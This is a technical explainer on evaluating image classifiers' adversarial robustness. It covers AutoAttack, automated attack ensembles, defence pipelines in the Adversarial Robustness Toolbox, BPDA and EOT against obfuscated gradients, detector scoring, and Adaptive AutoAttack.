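Auto-PGD searches for any adversarial example within the limit, whereas FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, searches for the *smallest* change that produces a wrong label. The attack succeeds if that change is within $\epsilon$. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and the target label as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it. In the two-pixel classifier the boundary is flat, so one step reaches $(0.575, 0.525)$, where cat and dog both score 6.9. Each pixel has moved by 0.025, and any further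 movement in the same direction changes the label to "dog".

Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 labels. The targeted version needs only the boundary between two labels. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that changes a randomly placed square of the picture, queries the model and keeps the change if it lowers the margin. It uses no gradients. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) defines the margin as the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The attack always uses the full permitted change, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes.

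This works even on the two-pixel classifier with both scores multiplied by 1,000, where cross-entropy gives no gradient, because the attack uses only the scores themselves. Suppose the search starts at $(0.63, 0.47)$, the corner of the permitted region that is worst for the attacker, where cat leads by 1,100. Each pixel counts as a square. Changing the first pixel to 0.57 cuts the lead to 380, so the attack keeps the change. Changing the second to 0.53 then puts dog ahead by 100, which changes the label to "dog".

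In AutoAttack, Square Attack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image. The schedule for shrinking them comes from the attack's original code and is designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops after 5,000, before the squares reach their smallest size.

### Worst case per example, and the cascade

AutoAttack combines the four results by taking the *worst case per example*, so a picture counts as broken if any attack in the suite breaks it. Croce and Hein's results illustrate this for a CIFAR-10 network by Alayrac and colleagues (2019), which labels 86.46% of unaltered pictures correctly.

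| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 60.17% |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | 56.27% |
| Targeted FAB | 56.81% |
| Square Attack | 66.37% |
| All four, worst case per example | 56.03% |

The average of the four attacks, 59.91%, would not be a useful measure of the model's robustness. The lowest single figure, 56.27%, is still too high, because the other three attacks broke 24 pictures that the best one could not. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 5,627 survived the best attack but only 5,603 survived all four. Combining attacks lowers the figure more when they succeed on different pictures. On a network by Wang and Zhang, 31.19% of pictures survived the best single attack and 29.35% survived the whole suite.

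Running several attacks also guards against the failure of any one. One 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% against the targeted DLR loss. Across all the deterministic models, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model. The other three were behind by as much as 89, 59 and 70 points.

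To save time, the software runs the attacks as a *cascade*. It applies the first attack to every correctly classified picture and each later attack only to the pictures that survived the earlier ones. For Alayrac and colleagues' network, the first attack would run on 8,646 pictures, the second on 6,017, and FAB and Square Attack on at most 5,627 each. This would take about 11.3 million gradient steps instead of 16.4 million. Apart from chance variation between runs, the order of the attacks doesn't affect the score, because a picture survives only if every attack fails on it.

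The cascade saves the most time on weak models. The first attack succeeds on nearly all of an ordinary classifier's pictures, leaving few for the later attacks, but a picture that survives to the end goes through every attack in full. The most robust models therefore take the longest to evaluate. The cascade also makes the later attacks' success counts hard to interpret. If Square Attack breaks five of the last 5,600 pictures, it may be weak, or it may have received only the hardest pictures. Croce and Hein had to run every attack on the full set to obtain the separate figures above.

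### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. Their introduction counts two exceptions, but the results contain only one. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

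In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps. With the same settings for every defence, AutoAttack therefore did about as well as, or better than, the evaluations designed by the defences' inventors. The large reductions may be due as much to weak original evaluations as to the strength of the suite.

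A handwritten-digit classifier with a robustness certificate provides a better check on the suite itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that at least 93.32% of its test pictures have no adversarial example within the limit, and AutoAttack found none for 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, so the suite missed at most 64 of the 10,000 pictures. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on this network and on every other digit classifier in the test.

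Croce and Hein modified the suite for models that make random choices. They averaged 20 gradients per step, as in EOT, and left out FAB because its adversarial examples are so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again. In all nine cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

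The test also showed a limit of the fixed budget. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, which makes its gradients misleading. FAB found no successful attacks, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The full suite reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 pictures, accuracy fell to 8.0%. The standard suite had shown that the defence was much weaker than claimed, but it still overestimated robust accuracy by more than a factor of two. The software now includes warnings for some models it doesn't suit.

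### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the default. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Researchers in neighbouring fields also use it. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) study attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained model. They ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images to measure how defences against those attacks affect robust accuracy. They found that each percentage-point reduction in reconstruction came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on $\epsilon$. A fixed suite is convenient for this kind of work because the researchers want a comparable number and aren't studying a new defence against adversarial examples.

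Some users trust Square Attack too much as a safeguard against gradient masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that gradient masking is unlikely to have inflated its results because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Including it gives some protection, but the score can remain far too high even when Square Attack works, as it did for Xiao and colleagues' network. On another CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 test, Square Attack left accuracy at 71.43%, while the targeted DLR attack left it at 0.53%. If that model had also masked its gradients, Square Attack's 5,000 queries would have given little protection.

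*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack is too strong to distinguish between ordinary models, because it reduces nearly every model without special training to less than 10% accuracy. The study therefore used PGD and FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. The models' scores differ more under these attacks, but some of the difference may come from how easily each model defeats a weak attack. Lowering $\epsilon$ would have been safer.

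Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to the fixed design in *Adversarial Frontiers*. AutoAttack tests a single $\epsilon$ at a time and doesn't show how close its score is to the best that known attacks could achieve. Its computing time is also fixed, so a user can't choose a rough answer in less time or a tighter one in more.

### Suites assembled by algorithm

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses an algorithm to choose the attacks and runs them in series. Each attack starts from the picture the previous one produced, whereas AutoAttack's components start afresh each time. The first attack may therefore bring the picture close to a decision boundary that the second can then cross. A projection between attacks keeps the total change within $\epsilon$.

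The algorithm has to choose the attacks, their order, and each attack's size limit and number of steps. With six attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, an option to do nothing, and eight values for each setting, there are about 90 million sequences of length three. Mao and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm that favored sequences with low robust accuracy and few gradient computations. The search took three GPU-days.

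The winning sequence runs a multi-targeted attack for 50 steps, the same attack for another 25, and then an attack on the margin for 125. Mao and colleagues found it using one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, then ran it on seven defences, including adversarial training. It gave a lower score than AutoAttack every time. Most of the improvements were tiny, such as 49.18% against 49.25%, but the gain was larger on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, at 38.30% against 40.03%. They also ran a separate search for each defence, which lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by only another 0.1 points on average. Systems such as Adaptive AutoAttack take this idea further.

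Mao and colleagues claim that their method is six times faster than AutoAttack, based on 800 gradient computations against 4,850. But the budgets Croce and Hein describe for AutoAttack add up to only 1,900 gradient steps for an image that withstands every attack, plus 5,000 Square Attack queries, which use no gradients. By that count, the saving in gradient computations is closer to a factor of two.

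Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, return to separate attacks scored by the worst case per example. Their program, AutoAE, builds the suite greedily. At each round it adds the attack and number of steps that break the most new pictures per additional step:

$$\max_{(A,\,t)} \; \frac{Q(S + (A,t)) - Q(S)}{t}.$$

$S$ is the suite so far, $Q$ is its success rate, and $t$ is the number of steps for the new attack $A$. Suppose one attack breaks 400 of 1,000 pictures in 50 steps, and another breaks 500 in 200 steps. The program picks the first because it breaks 8 pictures per step, while the second breaks 2.5. If the second would break 120 of the remaining pictures, its rate falls to 0.6 per step, and the program compares that rate with those of the other candidates.

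An attack added to a suite never breaks more new pictures than it would if added to only part of that suite. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that the greedy suite achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. If the best suite would break half the pictures, the greedy suite is guaranteed to break only about 32%. The guarantee applies to the model and pictures used to build the suite, not to new defences.

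Liu and colleagues built one suite for $\ell_\infty$ limits and another for $\ell_2$, using two older adversarially trained models and no more than 1,000 steps per suite. They ran both suites unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. In all but one case, the suites matched or beat AutoAttack and, where results existed, Composite Adversarial Attacks. They also set a new lowest score for 29 defences.

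On 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, AutoAE improved on AutoAttack by less than 0.2 points. The largest improvements were 3.28 points on one CIFAR-10 model under an $\ell_2$ limit and 1.44 on an ImageNet model. Liu and colleagues also report that a suite built specifically for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defence reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general suite. That suite uses only standard gradient attacks with 664 steps in total, so a 20-point drop is hard to believe without independent confirmation.

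Scionis and colleagues use a similar greedy rule, but they choose attacks that search for the smallest successful change, as FAB does. One run then gives a score for every $\epsilon$, and the user can choose a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, where each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query. They built their suites on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. They pooled the smallest changes found by any of their candidate attacks to represent the best known attack, and gave a suite 100% if it did equally well at every $\epsilon$.

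With 12,000 queries, the new suites matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and on 12 under $\ell_2$. AutoAttack uses at most 7,566 queries at a single $\epsilon$. But it already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under $\ell_\infty$, so it was nearly as good as the whole pool of attacks on these models. It did worse under $\ell_2$. On one ImageNet model, it scored 93.67% and the new suite scored 98.42%. Part of such a gap may arise because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten values of $\epsilon$ and interpolated linearly between the results.

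All three groups built their suites on models with informative gradients, mostly adversarially trained ones. On such models, a gradient-free attack adds little for the computation it requires. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues included one among their candidates. Mao and colleagues did include one under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but it was not part of the winning sequence. A defence like Xiao and colleagues' could therefore appear more robust on these suites than on AutoAttack. Anyone who uses one of them on a new kind of defence should also run Square Attack.

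## How does a pipeline apply a defence and then attack the defended model?

An attack suite gives one model a score, but a developer who adds a defence wants to know how much robustness the defence contributes. Finding out takes two attacks:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on unaltered test pictures.
2. Attack the model and record its robust accuracy.
3. Add the defence.
4. Measure accuracy on the unaltered pictures again, because the defence may have lowered it.
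5. Attack the defended model afresh, using the same pictures and the same threat model.

Skipping step 2 can make a harmful defence look useful. Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value in the input picture with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with a better one. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the combination was worse than adversarial training alone. It looks like a gain only when compared with an ordinary network, whose accuracy drops to zero at this limit. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack that Buckman and colleagues used during training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

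Step 5 needs a new attack because replaying the adversarial examples from step 2 only shows whether the defence undoes those particular changes. The new attack may also need more computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not make a model more robust by slowing the attack from one second per picture to ten. A developer who changes the defence after step 5 has to repeat the step with an attack designed for the new version.

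### Where the defence sits

| Defence | Position | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Between the submitted picture and the classifier | A usable gradient that reaches back to the submitted picture |
| Randomisation | In an input filter or inside the network | The distribution of the random choices, but not the choice made for a given picture |
| Ensemble | Around several classifiers | Every member and the rule that combines them |
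| Robust training | In the weights | The final weights |
| Detection | Beside the classifier | The detector's decision as well as the label |
| Output postprocessing | After the classifier's scores | The scores from before the change |

The wrapper in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has separate slots for input filters, output changes and normalisation (the routine rescaling of pixel values), according to *art.estimators*. A slot can hold a list of several defences, which the software applies in sequence (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). Robust training needs no slot because it produces new weights.

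Each input filter has a forward function, which alters the image, and a function called `estimate_gradient`, which passes a gradient back through the filter. For example, when PGD is run against a classifier protected by JPEG compression, the wrapper compresses the image, runs the classifier on the result and computes the gradient with respect to the compressed image. `estimate_gradient` then converts this into a gradient for the image the attacker submitted. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor*, it returns the gradient unchanged by default, which is the simplest form of BPDA.

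*advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes another library, which implements JPEG compression, smoothing and similar filters as PyTorch modules that users can attach to the model. This makes the defence part of the network, so users are less likely to leave it out of the gradient by accident. But automatic differentiation gives a gradient of zero for operations such as rounding, so users still have to supply a substitute.

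Two flags in ART, `apply_fit` and `apply_predict`, determine whether a filter runs during training, prediction or both. Under the documented defaults, spatial smoothing runs only at prediction, Cutout (which blanks out part of each picture) only in training, and JPEG compression in both. If a user adds JPEG compression and then retrains the model, the before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of compression and retraining. Both flags are off by default for InverseGAN, which rebuilds each picture with a generative network. A user who overlooks this could run all five steps without applying the defence.

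A user can also apply a defence at prediction but leave it out of the gradient, for example by filtering the pictures in a separate script before passing them to the wrapper. The attack then optimises against the bare classifier, while the score comes from the filtered one. A high score in step 5 may only mean that the attack targeted the wrong model.

According to the *art.defences.postprocessor* documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) leaves output changes out of its loss and class gradients. This is often harmless. Rounding the output probabilities to three decimals, for example, rarely changes which label comes first, and the attack works better when its gradient leaves out the rounding. Random noise can change the order more easily. ART's default noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and if two labels have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, noise of that size reverses their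 order about 36% of the time. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary will therefore often fail, and because its gradient leaves out the noise, the gradient does not direct it further.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They distinguish three types, which are shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adopts the same classification.

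A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong. Write $g$ for an input filter and $L$ for the classifier's loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla L(g(x), y),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of the filter's derivatives. If $g$ rounds each pixel, $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere. The product is then zero too, however informative the classifier's own gradient is.

BPDA runs the real filter forwards but replaces $J_g$ with the derivatives of a smooth stand-in. Many filters are meant to leave a picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix, which leaves

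$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla L(g(x), y).$$

In other words, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture and applies it to the unfiltered one.

Take the two-pixel classifier again, which computes $12x_1$ for cat and $8x_2 + 2.7$ for dog, and add a filter that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05. With the exact gradient, PGD never moves. With BPDA and steps of 0.02, it takes two steps:

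| Step | Submitted picture | After rounding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) | cat |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.52) | (0.60, 0.50) | cat |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.53) | (0.55, 0.55) | dog |

The first step appears to have no effect, since the rounded picture is unchanged. BPDA's gradient still points towards "dog", so the attack continues. Attacks using BPDA often need more steps because its gradients are approximate.

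The attack uses the stand-in only for the backward pass. If it used the stand-in for the forward pass too, it would be optimising against a different model from the defended one. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

The choice of stand-in also matters. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for each tenth that the value exceeds. Athalye and colleagues designed a stand-in by hand, in which entry $k$ of $l$ is

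$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For 0.66, this formula gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding every entry up recovers the real code. Their paper says to round down, which is evidently a slip. On a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, the original attack reduced accuracy to 50% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA with the formula as a stand-in reduced it to 1% at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. ART replaces its default with the same formula for thermometer encoding.

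Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, compared three general-purpose stand-ins on a network with the same kind of encoding. They ran 50 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at 4/255, or about 0.016:

| Stand-in | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5% |
| 1×1 convolution (a learned linear function, applied at each pixel) | 8.9% |
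| Two convolutional layers with a non-linear step between them | 3.7% |

They trained the convolutional stand-ins to imitate the real encoding. The non-linear stand-in worked best because the encoding is non-linear, and using the identity alone would have made the model look five times as robust. The order was reversed for JPEG compression. On one model that used it, attacking with the identity left 84.0% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the two-layer network. Yao and colleagues attribute the network's weaker result to overfitting on limited training data. No stand-in is best for every filter, so a careful evaluation includes several.

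The 84.0% also shows that repairing one component may not be enough. That model had a second defence, a "reverse sigmoid" layer that distorts the output scores to corrupt the gradient. When Yao and colleagues' software removed both defences from the model used to compute the attack, and also chose better attacks, robust accuracy on the original model fell to 5.24%.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

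Random defences make the gradient *stochastic*, so a gradient computed for one random choice may be misleading for the next. EOT uses the average loss over the possible transformations $t$ of the input instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack can estimate it from $k$ samples:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y).$$

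Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, is one such defence. Its inventors had tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations limited to 0.031. The defence also divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode, so they had to fix that too.

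Xie and colleagues' defence resizes each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels across and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. They attacked a small, fixed set of these and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to run through all 12,528 combinations because it draws new samples at every step, and the sampling errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

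Randomness also makes it less obvious what counts as a success. Suppose the model mislabels an altered picture 90% of the time. Yao and colleagues evaluate each picture ten times and report the mean, so this one would count as about nine tenths of a success. Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required the model to be wrong all ten times. The same picture would count as a success only 35% of the time under that rule. Even so, they reduced the random-resizing defence to 0.0% accuracy with it. A pipeline has to use the same rule for both attacks, or the comparison will partly measure the change of rule.

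### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

When a defence runs a long computation on each picture, backpropagation multiplies many derivatives, so the gradient may shrink towards zero (*vanish*) or become very large (*explode*).

Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. To classify $x$, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. This is meant to discard the attacker's changes, since the generator produces only ordinary-looking pictures.

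Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the search. The attacker writes the picture as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The attack can then adjust $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't involve $g$ at all. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues solved

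$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and $c$ sets how much weight that receives. The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The attack took up to a minute per picture and always found an adversarial example that the generator could produce. On average, the changes were about 1.5 times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier.

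The type of gradient masking doesn't always determine which technique will get around it. PixelDefend, another defence that cleans up images with a generative model, has vanishing gradients, but Athalye and colleagues broke it with BPDA. They combined BPDA with EOT against filters that were both random and non-differentiable.

### Results on published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely circumvented and one, Defense-GAN, as partially circumvented. The table omits one of the seven, a detector.

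| Defence | Remedy | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | EOT | Tested with one step only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 70% or more | 55% |

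The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, withstood attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness, another result that requires a baseline from step 2.

Defense-GAN's 55% is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues think its underlying idea offers no protection and that the defence withstood attacks only because its search for the closest picture is imperfect.

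### Checking surrogate results on the original model

That imperfect search also explains why reparameterisation is missing from Defense-GAN's row. The attack succeeded on every picture against an idealised version of the defence that always finds the closest picture. It failed against the real defence, because the real search often moves an adversarial example to a slightly different picture. A pipeline that counted the successes against the idealised version would have reported 0% robust accuracy, although the best attack on the real defence left 55%.

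The idealised Defense-GAN is a surrogate, as is a model from which IBM's gradient unmasker has removed a node. Yao and colleagues use surrogates only to produce candidates and then test each candidate on the original, because an input that fools the surrogate may not fool the defended model. For example, without the rounding filter, the two-pixel classifier mistakes the cat picture $(0.576, 0.53)$ for a dog, with scores of 6.94 for dog and 6.91 for cat. The filter rounds the picture to $(0.60, 0.55)$, which the classifier correctly labels as a cat, with scores of 7.20 for cat and 7.10 for dog.

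The candidate must also stay within the original threat model's limit, which applies to the picture the attacker submits, before any filtering or rescaling. Suppose a classifier divides each pixel value by 0.25 as part of normalisation, and an attack on the surrogate applies a limit of 0.031 to the rescaled values. The attack then changes the real pixels by less than 0.008, a quarter of what the threat model allows, and the defence looks stronger than it is. The opposite mistake allows changes that are too large. The reparameterisation formula discourages large changes but does not forbid them, so the pipeline has to measure every candidate's distance from the original picture.

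The threat model also limits what the attacker knows. The inventors of the input transformations thought it particularly important that the attacker could not access the random choices made at test time. EOT stays within this limit because it needs only the distribution of those choices. If the attack had read the actual choices in advance, its success would not have refuted the robustness claim.

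### Scoring a model with a detector

A detector lets the model reject an input instead of labelling it. An attack then succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label *and* the detector accepts the picture. Yao and colleagues use a measure called robust test error, which they take from Stutz and colleagues. Write $a(x) = 1$ if the detector accepts a picture and $w(x) = 1$ if the classifier mislabels it, with 0 otherwise. For test pictures $x_n$ and their altered versions $x'_n$,

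$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_n \max\{a(x_n)\,w(x_n),\; a(x'_n)\,w(x'_n)\}}{\sum_n \max\{a(x_n),\; a(x'_n)\}},$$

and robust accuracy is 1 minus this error. The numerator counts the pictures with an accepted mistake in either version. The denominator leaves out any picture for which the detector rejects both versions.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 unaltered pictures, and its detector wrongly rejects 50 of them. An attack changes the label of 800 pictures, but the detector catches 500 of these, so 300 attacks succeed. If the detector also rejects the altered versions of the 50 pictures it wrongly rejected, the error rate is 300/950, and robust accuracy is 68.4%. A pipeline that ignored the detector would report a robust accuracy of 20%.

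A useless detector can get a perfect score on this measure. One that rejects 900 of the 1,000 unaltered pictures and every altered one would have an error of 0/100. The pipeline therefore has to report how many unaltered pictures the detector rejects, which it can measure in step 4.

The success test used during the attack also has to include the detector's decision. If AutoAttack's cascade counted every wrong label as a success, it would drop the 500 pictures that the detector caught, and the later attacks would not be run on them to find versions that pass.

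An attack sometimes works better if it ignores the detector's gradient. The seventh defence that Athalye and colleagues broke uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. The defence's inventors, who did not propose it as a complete defence, had tried an adaptive attack with an extra loss term for evading the detector, but the attack never succeeded. The gradient of that term depends on the current nearest neighbours, which can change as the attack alters the picture. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and searched for pictures that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. This reduced accuracy to 2% at a limit of 0.015, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

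## Can software design an attack for a defence it has not seen?

Athalye and colleagues broke each defence by reading it, working out what was wrong with its gradient and choosing a remedy. Yao and colleagues observed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same reusable parts, so a program could search through the combinations. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, takes a defended model and some labelled pictures, tries many attacks and returns the sequence of attacks that makes the model misclassify the most pictures. The tool has access to every operation in the model but is given no description of the defence.

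### The search space

Each candidate attack combines choices from three lists:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Attack algorithm | Auto-PGD, FAB, Square Attack, PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, NES |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, DLR, the highest wrong score minus the correct one (hinge), the correct label's score alone, logit matching |
| Change to the model | Remove a layer, or replace its backward pass with one of three BPDA stand-ins |

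Most of the algorithms have their own settings. PGD, for example, can take between 20 and 200 steps, and its step size can vary by a factor of 1,000. The search also sets how often to repeat an attack and, if the model involves randomness, how many gradients to average. With most losses, the attack can aim for any wrong label or a particular one, and can use either the raw scores or the softmax probabilities.

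One option, NES, estimates a gradient from the model's outputs on hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of the picture. It works on models whose real gradient is useless, but it is slow. Another option, logit matching, alters a picture so that its scores move closer to those of an ordinary picture from another class, which can help an adversarial example get past a detector.

Some combinations make little sense, such as the DLR loss computed from probabilities. Yao and colleagues left them in and relied on the search to discard them. They also kept old, weak attacks because a detector that catches a strong attack may miss a weak one.

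The three lists roughly match the gradient unmasker, loss function composer and meta-optimiser in IBM's patent application. IBM's design diagnoses the fault before repairing it, whereas Adaptive AutoAttack tries the repairs and keeps whatever works. Adaptive AutoAttack may remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions, so it could take the multiplication by 1,000 out of the two-pixel classifier. It could also get around the multiplication with a hinge loss on the raw scores. It prefers whichever repair makes the original model misclassify more pictures.

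### How the search works

The software first chooses a surrogate, an altered version of the model. It tries BPDA everywhere it applies, then tries removing each removable layer, testing these changes with a default attack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It keeps the altered model whose adversarial examples work best on the original. This brute-force search takes only a fraction of the total time. The surrogate then stays fixed, so the software can miss a change that would have helped only some other attack.

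Next, the software looks for an attack to run on the surrogate. It gives each candidate $a$ a score on a set of pictures $D$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\bigl(c(a,x) - \lambda\,\ell(a,x)\bigr).$$

Here $c(a,x)$ is 1 if the attack turns $x$ into an adversarial example for the original model, and 0 otherwise. The term $\ell$, based on the cross-entropy, breaks ties between attacks that succeed on the same number of pictures. Such ties are common when $D$ is small.

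The Tree of Parzen Estimators method proposes the candidates. It divides the attacks tried so far into a high-scoring group and the rest, then proposes settings it estimates to be common in the first group and rare in the second. In one run of 100 trials on an adversarially trained model, it proposed Auto-PGD 18 times and NES 7 times. The method beat random search by 1.3 points on average and by 8.0 points on one defence. Yao and colleagues still consider random search competitive, and it is easier to run on many machines at once. Most of the tool's strength therefore seems to come from the parts in its search space.

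Testing every candidate on 10,000 pictures would take too long, so the software uses *successive halving*, which spends more computation on fewer candidates in each round:

| Round | Attacks tested | Pictures | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

After each round, the software keeps the best quarter of the attacks and doubles the number of pictures. One attack is left after 11,200 runs, compared with 640,000 for testing all 64 attacks on the full set. The best attack can still be eliminated by chance, because each picture in the first round changes an attack's score by a full percentage point.

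The software adds the winning attack to the sequence, removes every picture on which that attack succeeds, and searches again on the rest. It normally stops after three attacks. Adaptive AutoAttack starts a new search for every defence, unlike Liu and colleagues' AutoAE, which reuses a suite it has already built.

The search for an attack can use the same images that determine the final score, because an adversarial example counts however much tuning it took to find. In ordinary machine learning, tuning a model on its test set would inflate the result.

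### The test on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. They added BPDA to AutoAttack because its gradient-based attacks would otherwise have failed on every defence with a non-differentiable part. For defences that make random choices, they used the version of AutoAttack designed for them.

They report that Adaptive AutoAttack found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples on ten of the defences. Two of those ten results come from runs with a larger budget. With the standard settings there are nine such improvements, the largest of them 38.1 points. These are some of the standard results:

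| Defence | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of inputs with low confidence | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% |
| Xiao and colleagues' network with abrupt outputs | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Detector trained on adversarial examples | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 44.78% | 44.69% |

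The tool's scores on five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench were within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's, and one was slightly worse. Yao and colleagues explain that these models improve the training procedure without adding a new kind of defence, and that the attacks the search found for them were all variations of Auto-PGD. This supports AutoAttack's scores for such models, since a much wider search found hardly anything that AutoAttack had missed.

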